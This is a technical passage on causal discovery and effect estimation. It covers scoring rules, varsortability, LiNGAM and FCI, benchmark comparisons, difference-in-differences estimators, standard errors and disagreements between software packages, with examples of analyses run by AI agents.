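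To avoid an arbitrary α, Silander and colleagues tried averaging over values from 1 to 100 and, separately, choosing the α that made the data most probable. The two methods gave the same graph as each other on every dataset, but the α chosen by the second method ranged from 2 to 51, so no single default would have suited all the datasets. *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (2012) instead proposes a modified score that removes the terms responsible for the sensitivity. An agent that calls a library's BDeu function without setting α uses whatever default the library's developers chose.

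### When units decide the direction

Other rules depend on the units of measurement. A least-squares score adds up the variance that the graph leaves unexplained in each variable, and a lower score is better. A variable with no causes in the graph adds its whole variance to the score. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, so Y has variance 2. If Y is recorded in units twice as large, every value of Y halves and its variance falls to 0.5.

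| | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Y halved | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

In the original units the score favours the true direction, and after the change it favours the reverse. With two variables, a least-squares score always favours the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. A Gaussian log-likelihood that estimates a separate noise variance for each variable instead adds up the logarithms of the unexplained variances, so it depends on their product. The two directions then tie in both rows, since 1 × 1 = 2 × 0.5 and 1 × 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) proves that changing the units never changes which graphs this likelihood favours. A tie is the right answer here, because with Gaussian noise the data contain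 no information about the direction.

Least squares nevertheless became the usual score for a popular family of methods that began with NOTEARS in 2018. These methods treat the graph as a table of continuous weights and adjust them all together, which is faster than testing graphs one by one. They did remarkably well on simulated data, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald argued in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the simulations made the task too easy. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance grows along the arrows. The paper defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance recovers the causal order, and 0.5 means that variance is uninformative. In the paper's linear simulations, which followed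 common practice, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS on the raw data. When they standardised the data, giving every variable a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and no method consistently performed best. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, independently found the same weakness in a four-variable example, where standardising the data reversed an arrow that NOTEARS had drawn correctly.

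### Replies to the varsortability critique

The main reply accepts that standardising hurts these methods but disputes the reason. In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) construct a three-variable system in which variance always increases along the arrows, yet the least-squares score is lower, and so better, for a graph with one arrow reversed (1.92) than for the true graph (2.0). High varsortability is therefore not enough to ensure that these methods find the true graph. They instead attribute the harm to the least-squares assumption that every variable has the same noise variance, which standardising badly violates. In simulated graphs of 50 variables, the largest noise variance after standardising was about 2,000 times the smallest.

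They also tested GOLEM-NV, a continuous method that allows unequal noise. With varsortability of 0.97 and a million observations, it made about 120 errors per graph, while a fast version of GES made fewer than one. A graph with no arrows would have had 50 errors. GOLEM-NV's result is evidence against the broad claim that high varsortability makes continuous methods succeed. It is weaker evidence against Reisach and colleagues' account of GOLEM-NV, because they had predicted that high varsortability would push it towards the wrong arrow directions.

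Weichwald, who co-wrote the 2021 critique, has since taken a more permissive view of varsortability. With Kugler and Henckel, he asks why researchers treat it as a flaw to remove from benchmarks rather than as another assumption that may hold in some real data. They add that the rescaling method in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) lowers varsortability but also moves the simulated systems closer to violating faithfulness. Sorting by variance still scores well on new benchmarks. In a time-series test from *Composable Causality* (2026), it scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for a method derived from NOTEARS.

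Under either explanation, someone reading an agent's report can trust a least-squares direction only if the units happen to suit the method, and a table that mixes dollars, years and kilograms gives no reason to think they do. Zheng and colleagues list standardising among the steps an agent might take without reporting it. Standardising can reverse arrows under least squares, although it does not affect which graph BIC favours in a linear-Gaussian model.

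### Why predictive fit is the wrong guide to covariates

An agent estimating an effect may also use the same formulas to choose which variables to adjust for in a regression. This can lead it to choose the wrong variables even with unlimited data. Suppose job applicants take a written test (X) and have an interview (Y), and the two results are independent, each with variance 1. A recruiter then gives each applicant an overall rating, C = X + Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The test result has no effect on the interview result, and a regression of Y on X correctly gives a coefficient of 0 and an R² of 0.

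Adding the rating, C, raises R² to 0.5 and changes the coefficient on X to −0.5. The rating is a collider, like the bell in the coin example, so adjusting for it makes X appear to have a negative effect when it has none. With 1,000 applicants, this false coefficient would be about 18 standard errors from zero. Adding C would improve the log-likelihood by about 347, far more than BIC's penalty of 3.45, and AIC and a test on new applicants would also favour including it.

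BIC gives the right answer on the same data when it scores whole graphs. The true graph, X → C ← Y, has two arrows. A graph in which X causes C and both cause Y fits all three variables equally well but needs a third arrow, so it scores 3.45 lower. The regression fails because its score measures only how well it predicts Y, and an effect of Y can predict Y very well. To leave C out, the agent would need information that no measure of fit contains, such as that the recruiter gave the rating after the interview.

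## Model classes and what they allow an analysis to conclude

An agent that does not know the order of events can sometimes still infer the direction of a causal arrow by assuming that effects take a particular form, such as a straight line plus noise. These assumptions define the model class, which is the set of models considered in an analysis. The same data can support an arrow from X to Y under one model class and no conclusion under another.

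### Markov equivalence

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C are equivalent. In general, two loop-free graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders A → B ← C in which A and C are not linked.

PC and GES summarise a set of equivalent graphs as a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which has an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph and a plain line where it differs. A plain line means that one of the two variables directly causes the other, not that they cause each other or that both directions are equally likely. The directions of the lines can also depend on one another. There are four ways to direct the two lines in A — B — C, but the set contains only three of them, because pointing both arrows at B would create a collider.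 An agent that directs each line separately, based on what seems plausible, can therefore produce a graph that is inconsistent with the data.

With only two variables, X → Y and Y → X imply the same independence relations, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) describes two common remedies, intervening or making further assumptions about the system.

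### One pair of variables in four model classes

Suppose that Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Regressing Y on X recovers this equation. Regressing X on Y gives X = 0.5Y plus a residual with variance 0.5. As in any linear regression, this residual is uncorrelated with the predictor, and because the variables are jointly Gaussian, it is also independent of the predictor. The backward equation therefore fits the data as well as the true one and also has independent noise, so a linear-Gaussian analysis cannot determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

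Now let X and the noise each be uniform on [−1, 1], with Y = X + noise as before. The backward slope is still 0.5. The forward residual is the noise, which ranges over [−1, 1] whatever the value of X, but the range of the backward residual depends on Y. When Y is 2, X and the noise must both be 1, so the residual is 0. When Y is 0, the noise is −X and X can take any value in its range, so the residual can be anything from −1 to 1.

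| Y | Possible values of X | Backward residual, X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The residual from regressing X on Y is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, since their squares have a correlation of −0.43. If we assume that effects are linear and noise is independent of the cause, only X → Y fits.

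LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this asymmetry. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem guarantees that the asymmetry exists for any linear pair unless X and the noise are both Gaussian. For tables with more variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM uses each variable in turn to predict the others. It puts the variable that is most nearly independent of the resulting residuals first in the causal order, removes its influence and repeats. The output is a single graph in which every line has a direction. When the noise is almost Gaussian, the method has little asymmetry to detect, and Kugler and colleagues know of no theory of how much data it then needs.

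Curved effects can also reveal the causal direction, even when the noise is Gaussian. Additive noise models assume that Y = f(X) + noise, where f may be a curve and the noise is independent of X. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the usual test, which is to fit a curve in each direction and check which residuals are independent of the predictor. For example, suppose X is Gaussian with mean 0, and Y is X² plus a little Gaussian noise. When Y is near 1, X is near 1 or −1, and when Y is near 4, X is near 2 or −2. The best prediction of X is 0 in both cases, so the residuals from predicting X get larger as Y grows, while the residuals from predicting Y do not depend on X.

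According to *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), the causal direction in additive noise models is generally identifiable. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) lists the five classes of exceptions, which include the linear-Gaussian case.

The method depends on fitting the right curve. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that a poor fit can leave dependent residuals even in the correct direction. The best straight line through the X² data is flat, so its residuals contain the whole curve and depend strongly on X. The correlation between X and Y is zero, so an agent that ran PC with a correlation test would probably report that the two are unrelated. PC itself does not require linear effects, but its implementations often test partial correlations, as Hulse and colleagues note, so the choice of test is a hidden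 assumption about the model class.

A hidden common cause can make the direction unrecoverable again. Suppose a hidden variable H is uniform on [−1, 1], X measures H exactly, and Y = H + noise. X and Y have the same joint distribution as in the uniform example, so LiNGAM would again infer X → Y. But changing X would not affect Y, because X only measures H. The direction can sometimes be recovered even when hidden causes are allowed. By 2014, researchers had established full identifiability with hidden variables for linear non-Gaussian models, though for no other class. That result requires each measured variable to have some variation of its own, so it does not cover this example, where X varies only with H.

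Ordinary LiNGAM also gives no warning when neither direction fits. If X and Y are each H plus separate noise, and all three sources are uniform on [−1, 1], the two directions fit equally badly. DirectLiNGAM still has to put one variable first, so the order it returns is due to chance.

### What FCI can conclude

FCI (fast causal inference) is the standard method that allows for hidden common causes. It uses independence tests, as PC does, but draws weaker conclusions from them. Its output is a PAG (partial ancestral graph), in which each line has a mark at both ends. If the way the data were selected has not distorted them, the marks have these meanings:

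| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables; they may also share a hidden cause |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other; they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The tests leave all of these possibilities open, and B may also cause A |

Two variables in a PAG can have a line between them even if neither directly affects the other, so a line does not necessarily represent a direct effect. A PAG also does not identify the hidden causes.

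For two correlated variables alone, FCI returns X o–o Y, but with more variables it can establish a cause. Suppose the recruiter's rating affects who gets a job offer. The test and interview results are independent, and each helps predict the offer, but neither does when the rating is held fixed. If the offer caused the rating, or if the two were related only through a hidden cause, the test result would not predict the offer. If the rating caused the offer and they also shared a hidden cause, holding the rating fixed would make the test result and the offer dependent. FCI can therefore establish that the rating causes the offer. It can't establish that the test result affects the rating, because a hidden cause of both would produce the same independences.

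FCI still relies on faithfulness, so in the advertising example it would put an arrowhead at sales on the line between sales and profit, wrongly ruling out any effect of sales on profit. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) points out that FCI may also give less information than PC when no common causes are missing.

### The main families of methods

The table draws on comparisons by Hulse and colleagues, by Zheng and colleagues, and by Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*.

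| Method | Main assumptions | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness; no hidden common causes | CPDAG | A wrong test result removes a real link or creates a false collider |
| FCI | Faithfulness | PAG | Many circles; the same testing errors as PC |
| GES | A condition similar to faithfulness; no hidden common causes; usually linear-Gaussian or categorical data | CPDAG | Weak links missing; search stuck at a second-best graph |
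| LiNGAM | Linear effects; non-Gaussian noise; no hidden common causes | One graph, fully directed | Definite but wrong arrows when an assumption fails |
| Additive noise models | Noise that is added to the effect and independent of the cause; usually curved effects; no hidden common causes | One graph, fully directed | Wrong direction, or none, when the fitted curve is poor |
| Latent-variable methods | Often linear effects and several measured variables for each hidden one | Graph that includes hidden variables | Wrong number of hidden variables; misleading names for them |

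Latent-variable methods look for patterns that a hidden cause leaves in the correlations. Suppose one trait influences the answers to four questions, with strength aᵢ for answer i, and each answer has its own independent noise. The covariance of answers i and j is then aᵢ × aⱼ times the variance of the trait, so cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) equals cov(1,3) × cov(2,4). This equality usually fails if the answers have a more complicated structure. In a sample, the two products are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst has to choose how large a difference to accept.

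Zheng and colleagues describe an analysis of this type, with 50 personality questions and almost 20,000 respondents. They caution that a hidden variable in the resulting graph might match a known trait, mix several groups of questions or reflect how people fill in questionnaires. An agent that labels such a variable "conscientiousness" adds an interpretation that the method did not supply.

Most of these methods also assume that the rows of the table are independent. Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems in causal structure learning*, applied a range of algorithms to UK COVID-19 data with one row for each of 866 consecutive days. They had to leave out the date because the algorithms treat the rows as having no order in time, even though one day's infections clearly affect hospital admissions on later days.

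### How far algorithms disagree on the same data

Hulse and colleagues compared four algorithms (PC, FCI, GES and LiNGAM) on 23 software-engineering datasets and found a median overlap of a quarter between pairs of algorithms. Some of the disagreement could reflect instability within each algorithm, which they measured by rerunning each one on random samples of 90% of the rows. On software-defect data, the average overlap between the resulting graphs was 0.84 for PC, 0.70 for GES, 0.59 for FCI and 0.52 for LiNGAM. On simulated project-management data, it was 0.64 for PC and 0.29 for LiNGAM. LiNGAM, the only one of the four that gives every edge a direction, was the least stable on all three types of data.

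Instability therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement between algorithms. Some of the rest may come from comparing different types of output, such as a plain line from PC and an arrow from LiNGAM. The paper's figures are also not entirely consistent. It reports that more than half the links usually change from one software release to the next, but its summary gives an average overlap of 0.67 for PC. Nobody knows the true graphs for most of these datasets, so the study cannot show which algorithm was right.

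Montagna and colleagues ran 11 methods on more than 60,000 simulated datasets, for which the correct answers were known. The standard datasets had nonlinear effects and additive Gaussian noise. Each of the others departed from that model in one way, such as hidden common causes or measurement error, and most methods did significantly worse on them. PC and GES did worse than random guessing on dense graphs with 20 variables, although they beat it on smaller graphs with fewer arrows.

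The most robust methods used score matching, which estimates how steeply the log probability of the data changes with each variable. They often found a usable causal order even when their assumptions failed. Montagna and colleagues suggest that this is because the slope tends to vary less for variables that don't affect any others in the graph. Like sorting by variance, this shortcut can work when the theory's conditions aren't met, but it isn't guaranteed to.

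*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* extended this work to 12 algorithms, including NOTEARS, and eight kinds of violation. The table gives the average number of errors for graphs with 10 variables and 2,000 observations. A graph with no arrows would have had about 20 errors.

| Data | PC | GES | DirectLiNGAM | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, equal Gaussian noise | 12.4 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 1.5 |
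| Hidden common causes added | 18.1 | 25.9 | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| Measurement error added | 19.4 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Curved effects | 17.1 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Standardised variables | 12.4 | 13.8 | 21.8 | 18.0 |

The study's conclusion that NOTEARS and similar methods are robust to everything except changes of scale seems too generous, since NOTEARS was hardly better than an empty graph when the effects were curved. Its excellent result in the top row depends on equal noise variances, which suit its least-squares score. DirectLiNGAM does badly in that row too, because Gaussian noise violates its main assumption.

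Both simulation studies probably overstate how well the methods would work on real data. Where a method needed tuning, the researchers used the settings that worked best for each dataset, and an agent can't identify those settings without the true graph. Both studies also counted undirected lines from PC and GES as correct whenever possible. *FoundCause* (2026) used a stricter rule that counts such a line as one correct arrow and one false one. On its 14 benchmark datasets, the best classical method averaged 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GES averaged 0.505.

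A method may not be the best choice even when its assumptions hold. Kugler and colleagues simulated linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, as DirectLiNGAM requires, using 50 variables and 1,000 observations. On random graphs, DirectLiNGAM did worse than FLOP, a BIC-based search designed for Gaussian noise. Few graphs were equivalent to the true one, so FLOP had few directions to guess, and guessing them added less error than DirectLiNGAM's estimation did. DirectLiNGAM did better on the chains described earlier, where FLOP's directions were mostly guesses.

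If algorithms disagree because they make different assumptions, an agent might try to work out which assumption has failed. *When Do Causal Discovery Algorithms Disagree?* (2026), an anonymous paper, tested this idea with seven algorithms and 240 simulated datasets. Its checks detected curved effects and non-Gaussian noise well, scoring 0.89 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For faithfulness and hidden common causes, they scored 0.50. The result for hidden causes is weak evidence, because only about 17 of the 4,174 links tested involved one. But it is expected in theory, since a hidden cause can leave the data unchanged, as in the thermometer example.

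Agreement between algorithms can also mislead when they share assumptions. *Causal Discovery from Data Assisted by Large Language Models* (Barakati, Molak and colleagues, 2025) compared LiNGAM with a version of PC that used prior knowledge from a language model, using data from a material whose electrical polarisation depends on its composition and structure. Both methods found the same main influences on polarisation, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But both assume that there are no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, so their agreement is not evidence for either assumption. According to the paper's introduction, polarisation in materials of this kind can also change the chemical composition, which would be a feedback loop.

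### Whether stronger assumptions are worth making

Strong assumptions can be worth making because weak ones often leave the original question unanswered. A result of X o–o Y, for example, doesn't help someone decide whether to change X. An assumption may also have good support from outside the data. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* notes that additive noise is a natural model when the variation comes from measuring an otherwise deterministic relation. An engineer who knows how a sensor works could reasonably rely on that model if only the effect is measured with error, since error in measuring the cause would violate it.

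The risk is that the assumption, not the data, supplies the answer. In the uniform example, LiNGAM rejects Y → X because the backward residual has a narrower range when Y is far from 0. But some models allow the size of the noise to depend on the cause. In that larger class, the following backward model reproduces the data exactly:

X = 0.5Y + (1 − |Y|/2) × U

Here U is uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of Y. Both directions now fit, and more data would not help choose between them. The direction is not identifiable for this pair, although it often is in models with varying noise.

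An analyst might still prefer X → Y because its equation is simpler, and here that would be correct. But the size of the noise often varies in real data. For example, spending usually varies more among rich households than among poor ones. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers choose between such assumptions largely by convention. They illustrate this with the assumption that the true graph has no equivalents, which would also make every arrow identifiable and is often nearly true of the random graphs in benchmarks. Few researchers would accept that assumption for real data just because it gives a complete answer.

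An agent that writes "LiNGAM shows that X causes Y" hides the fact that this conclusion depends on its choice of model class. A more accurate sentence would be "X causes Y if the effect is linear, the noise is independent of the cause and there is no hidden common cause". Someone who knows how X and Y arose could then judge whether those conditions are plausible.

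## Choices in estimating the size of an effect

Even when everyone agrees which variable affects which, estimating the size of the effect requires further choices, as a study of mental health care in Brazil illustrates. From 2002, Brazil opened community mental health centres to replace stays in psychiatric hospitals, and municipalities received them in different years. *The Effects of a Large-Scale Mental Health Reform* (Dias and Fontes, 2024) estimates that opening a centre raised the homicide rate by 0.149 per 10,000 people, or 7.7% of its previous level. One possible reason is that hospital stays had kept some severely ill patients from committing violence or suffering it.

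### The forks between question and number

A fork here is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options, not the graph pattern of the same name. The table lists this study's forks in the order an analyst would usually reach them.

| Fork | Choice in the study | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average effect over five years, in municipalities that opened a centre | Average over two years, or over residents instead of municipalities |
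| Sample and exclusions | 5,180 municipalities, 2002–2016, using only openings from 2003 on | Only openings with at least five years of later data |
| Exposure | Year the first centre of any type opened | Year the municipality began hiring for it |
| Outcome | Homicides in death records | A broader measure of violent crime |
| Adjustment set | State-by-year differences, income, welfare spending, age and sex, and trends tied to earlier characteristics | No controls, or only characteristics from before the opening |
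| Research design | Difference-in-differences | Adjustment for measured confounders, or an instrumental variable |
| Estimator | One that allows effects to differ between early and late openings | A standard regression with one treatment effect |
| Standard errors | Clustered by municipality | Clustered by state |
| Software | One implementation of the estimator | Another implementation |

Changing the estimand from the average effect over five years to the average over two alone nearly halves the result, from 0.149 to 0.082, or about 4% of the previous homicide rate. Both estimates are correct for their time spans, so a report that gives one without its time span is hard to interpret.

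Exposure began partly before a centre opened, because municipalities hired psychiatrists and other staff in the preceding year, so the last year counted as untreated was already partly treated. This probably matters little for homicide, which showed no clear change before the openings, but it would matter a lot for an analysis of staffing.

Dias and Fontes also reran the analysis without controls, and their main results stayed similar. But the estimated effect on deaths from suicide, overdose and alcohol was close to zero, and its sign changed when they added or removed certain trends. The centre could also have affected controls measured after it opened, such as local income. Adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects can hide part of the treatment's effect or, if the variable is a collider, create a false one. The list of controls also doesn't fully determine the adjustment. *A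 formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) points out that different estimators may by default adjust for different things, and that one of them uses changes in the covariates.

### Three designs and their assumptions

The research design determines which untestable premise the estimate depends on. The table states the premises for the Brazilian question.

| Design | Identification assumption | What the data can check | What remains untestable |
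|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for measured confounders | Among municipalities with the same measured characteristics, having a centre is unrelated to what homicide would be without one | Whether comparable municipalities exist with and without centres | Whether they differ in something unmeasured |
| Difference-in-differences | Without the centres, homicide would have changed equally in both groups, and a centre has no effect before it opens | Whether the groups moved together beforehand | Whether they would have continued to |
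| Instrumental variable | Some third variable affects who gets a centre, shares no causes with homicide, and affects homicide only through the centres | Whether it affects who gets a centre | Whether it affects homicide in any other way, and, unless it is random, whether it shares causes with homicide |

Difference-in-differences can remove bias from some confounders that would distort a simple comparison. If one municipality has always been more violent than another for reasons nobody measured, comparing changes in violence removes that constant gap. A gang war that began just as a centre opened would still bias the estimate.

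*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes an example of instrumental variables. A campaign mailed letters to randomly chosen voters before a November election, and researchers wanted to know whether voting in that election made people more likely to vote again in January. Suppose the letters raised turnout by 5 percentage points in November and 1 point in January. Dividing 1 by 5 gives an effect of 20 percentage points for people who voted in November only because of the letter. This also assumes that the letter put nobody off voting. But if half the January increase came from people remembering the letter, the true effect would be 10 points, even though the turnout figures would be the same.

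Sawarni and colleagues gave 174 causal questions from published papers and textbooks to GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken. It named the right broad design for 81% of them but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. In 42 cases it left out necessary controls. In 24 cases, all based on one study of home visits to children, it treated the data as a randomised experiment and adjusted for nothing, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". The scoring is strict, since only one answer per question counts as correct. In 28 cases the model was marked wrong for a name for the estimand that many economists would accept.

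### How an estimator can reverse the sign

*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls difference-in-differences arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. For years, the standard way to estimate an effect with this design was two-way fixed effects, a regression with a baseline for each unit, an adjustment for each year and a single treatment effect. When units start treatment at different times, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign.

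Suppose two groups of equal size would both have an outcome of 10 every year without treatment. One starts treatment in year 2 and the other in year 3.

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Treatment raises the early group's outcome by 1 in year 2, and this effect grows to 3 in year 3. It raises the late group's outcome by 1 in year 3. If the early group serves as the comparison for the late one, the estimated effect is −1, although every true effect is positive, because between years 2 and 3 the late group gained 1 and the early group gained 2. The comparison assumes that the early group's effect had stopped changing, so that any further change in its outcome shows how the late group's outcome would have changed without treatment.

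The full regression averages this −1 with a valid comparison from years 1 to 2, when the early group gained 1 and the late group was still untreated, and returns 0. This equals 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3, where the largest effect has a negative weight. If the early group's effect had grown to 5 instead of 3, the regression would have returned −1.

Newer estimators never use treated units as comparisons. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method groups units by when they start treatment. It compares each group's change since the last year before treatment with the change among units not yet treated, then averages the results with nonnegative weights. Imputation methods estimate unit and year baselines from untreated observations only, use them to predict the treated units' outcomes without treatment, and average the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.

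If the example had a third group of the same size that never received treatment and stayed at 10, both newer methods would recover the effects of 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.67. The old regression would return 1, which has the right sign but gives no weight to the effect of 3. Without the third group, nobody is untreated in year 3, so the newer methods can estimate only the early group's effect in year 2. The newer methods still depend on parallel trends.

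In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 specifications (complete sets of analytic choices) from 116 economics papers. The old and new estimates had opposite signs in about 15% of comparisons with the Callaway–Sant'Anna approach and 12% with imputation. Many of these reversals were noise around zero. Hull estimates the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4% for Callaway–Sant'Anna and 0.7% for imputation. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors that were on average 40% larger for Callaway–Sant'Anna and 9% larger for imputation.

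In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) repeated the exercise for two business journals and found more reversals (25% and 18%), though from fewer than 30 papers for each method. Published results have also passed checks by authors and referees that an agent's first regression has not. On one social-science question in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code used two-way fixed effects 75% of the time, while Codex and the human teams each used it 50% of the time.

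### Why clustering can decide significance

An analyst with a sound estimate still has to decide how many independent pieces of evidence support it. The Brazilian data have 15 yearly rows for each municipality, and a municipality with an unusually high homicide rate one year will often have an unusually high rate the next. Clustering standard errors by municipality allows for this correlation and treats only different municipalities as independent.

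Suppose that 20 of 40 states adopt a policy, each state has 50 towns, and the estimated effect is 0.10. If the towns were independent, the standard error would be 0.04, and the estimate would be significant because it is 2.5 standard errors from zero. But towns in the same state share weather, police forces and budgets. If their errors have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error rises to 0.074, and the estimate is 1.3 standard errors from zero.

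A common rule is to cluster standard errors at the level at which treatment varies, which supports Dias and Fontes's choice of municipalities. Someone could argue for clustering by state because crime can spread between neighbouring towns, but the study's controls already remove shocks that affect a whole state equally. The standard error of the five-year estimate is 0.044 and would have to grow by about 70% before the result lost significance at the 5% level. The two-year estimate is 0.082 with a standard error of 0.041, and almost any increase in that error would make it insignificant.

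Clustering by state would also leave only 27 clusters, counting the federal district. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) note that clustered standard errors are valid when there are many independent clusters. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small, which produces false positives. *Improved Inference for CSDID* (2026) finds this problem at least as severe for the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator as for older methods, and proposes a jackknife, which re-estimates the effect leaving out one cluster at a time.

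The choice of software can also change the standard error. *How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands*, a guide from the developers of one such command, describes two commands that gave the same estimates but standard errors 8–10% apart. One treats the timing of each unit's treatment as random and the other as fixed. A difference of that size could determine whether the two-year homicide effect counts as significant.

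### Six packages with the same instructions

Packages can also disagree about the estimate itself. In *Six Packages, One Estimator*, the economist Scott Cunningham (2026) describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write 96 scripts that ran 16 specifications in six packages across R, Stata and Python. Every script used Dias and Fontes's data, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method and the same comparison group, and the specifications differed only in their covariates. One of the Python packages, diff-diff, silently failed on most of the specifications, so he left it out of most of the analysis. The table shows some estimated effects on homicide from the other five packages.

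| Covariates | did (R) | ddml (R) | differences (Python) | csdid (Stata) | csdid2 (Stata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Three economic variables | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Population trend only | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.47 |

(These figures are not directly comparable with the published 0.149, because the estimator, the controls and the averaging differ.)

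The disagreement came almost entirely from specifications with the population trend, a variable with values of around 10 billion. Other covariates, such as the rural share of the population, are below 1. A package fits its models by inverting a matrix built from products of the covariates, and the gap in scale was too large for the roughly 16 digits a computer stores for each number. The R package `did` detected the problem in nine of the 16 specifications and returned an effect of exactly zero, with no standard error and no warning.

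Cunningham then standardised the covariates and reran everything. The zeros disappeared. The slides list new values for six of those nine estimates, ranging from 0.49 to 0.72. But the packages still gave different estimates, and the gap grew for three specifications.

The remaining cause was near-perfect separation, which occurs when the covariates almost completely predict which municipalities opened a centre. Some groups had as few as 47 treated municipalities, against about 4,000 comparison municipalities. The method estimates each municipality's probability p of treatment and weights the comparison municipalities by p/(1 − p). A comparison municipality with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with p = 0.99 gets 99, so small differences in how packages estimate extreme probabilities can change the answer substantially.

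By default, csdid and csdid2 estimate these probabilities with a technique that forces the two groups to match exactly on the covariates, which can produce more extreme weights. According to Cunningham's slides, this is a different estimator from the default in did. ddml uses machine learning instead. The packages therefore use the same general method but not the same estimator. Mistakes in Claude Code's scripts could also look like differences between packages, but the packages agree closely without the population trend, so such mistakes are unlikely to be the main explanation.

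Cunningham also measured how much of the variation in the estimates came from each choice. With five packages and standardised covariates, 53% came from the choice of covariates, 33% from the choice of package and 15% from packages responding differently to the same covariates. These shares may not hold for other datasets, since this one contains an unusually troublesome variable.

The statistician Andrew Gelman drew wider attention to the audit in *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), a blog post that quotes Cunningham's range of 0.45 to 2.38 for identical specifications. The 2.38 seems to have come from the package that Cunningham excluded, since the charts for the other five show no estimate that high. Gelman was not surprised that packages handle perfect separation differently, and suggested that researchers can learn only so much from one observational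 dataset of this kind. The estimates of 0.00 may be the greater danger in an automated analysis, because an agent that overlooks the missing standard error could report that the centres had no effect on homicide.

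## What happened when many human teams analysed the same data

An analysis can involve many choices and still give a stable answer if competent analysts tend to make the same choices or if their different choices hardly matter. Many-analysts studies test this by giving independent analysts the same data and hypothesis. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues did this in a well-known 2018 study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, which asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so one team found slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin and another found nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

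In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain-imaging dataset and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that these differences affected the results. The main outcome was a yes-or-no answer for each hypothesis, so the study shows how often the teams' answers differed but not how far apart their estimates were.

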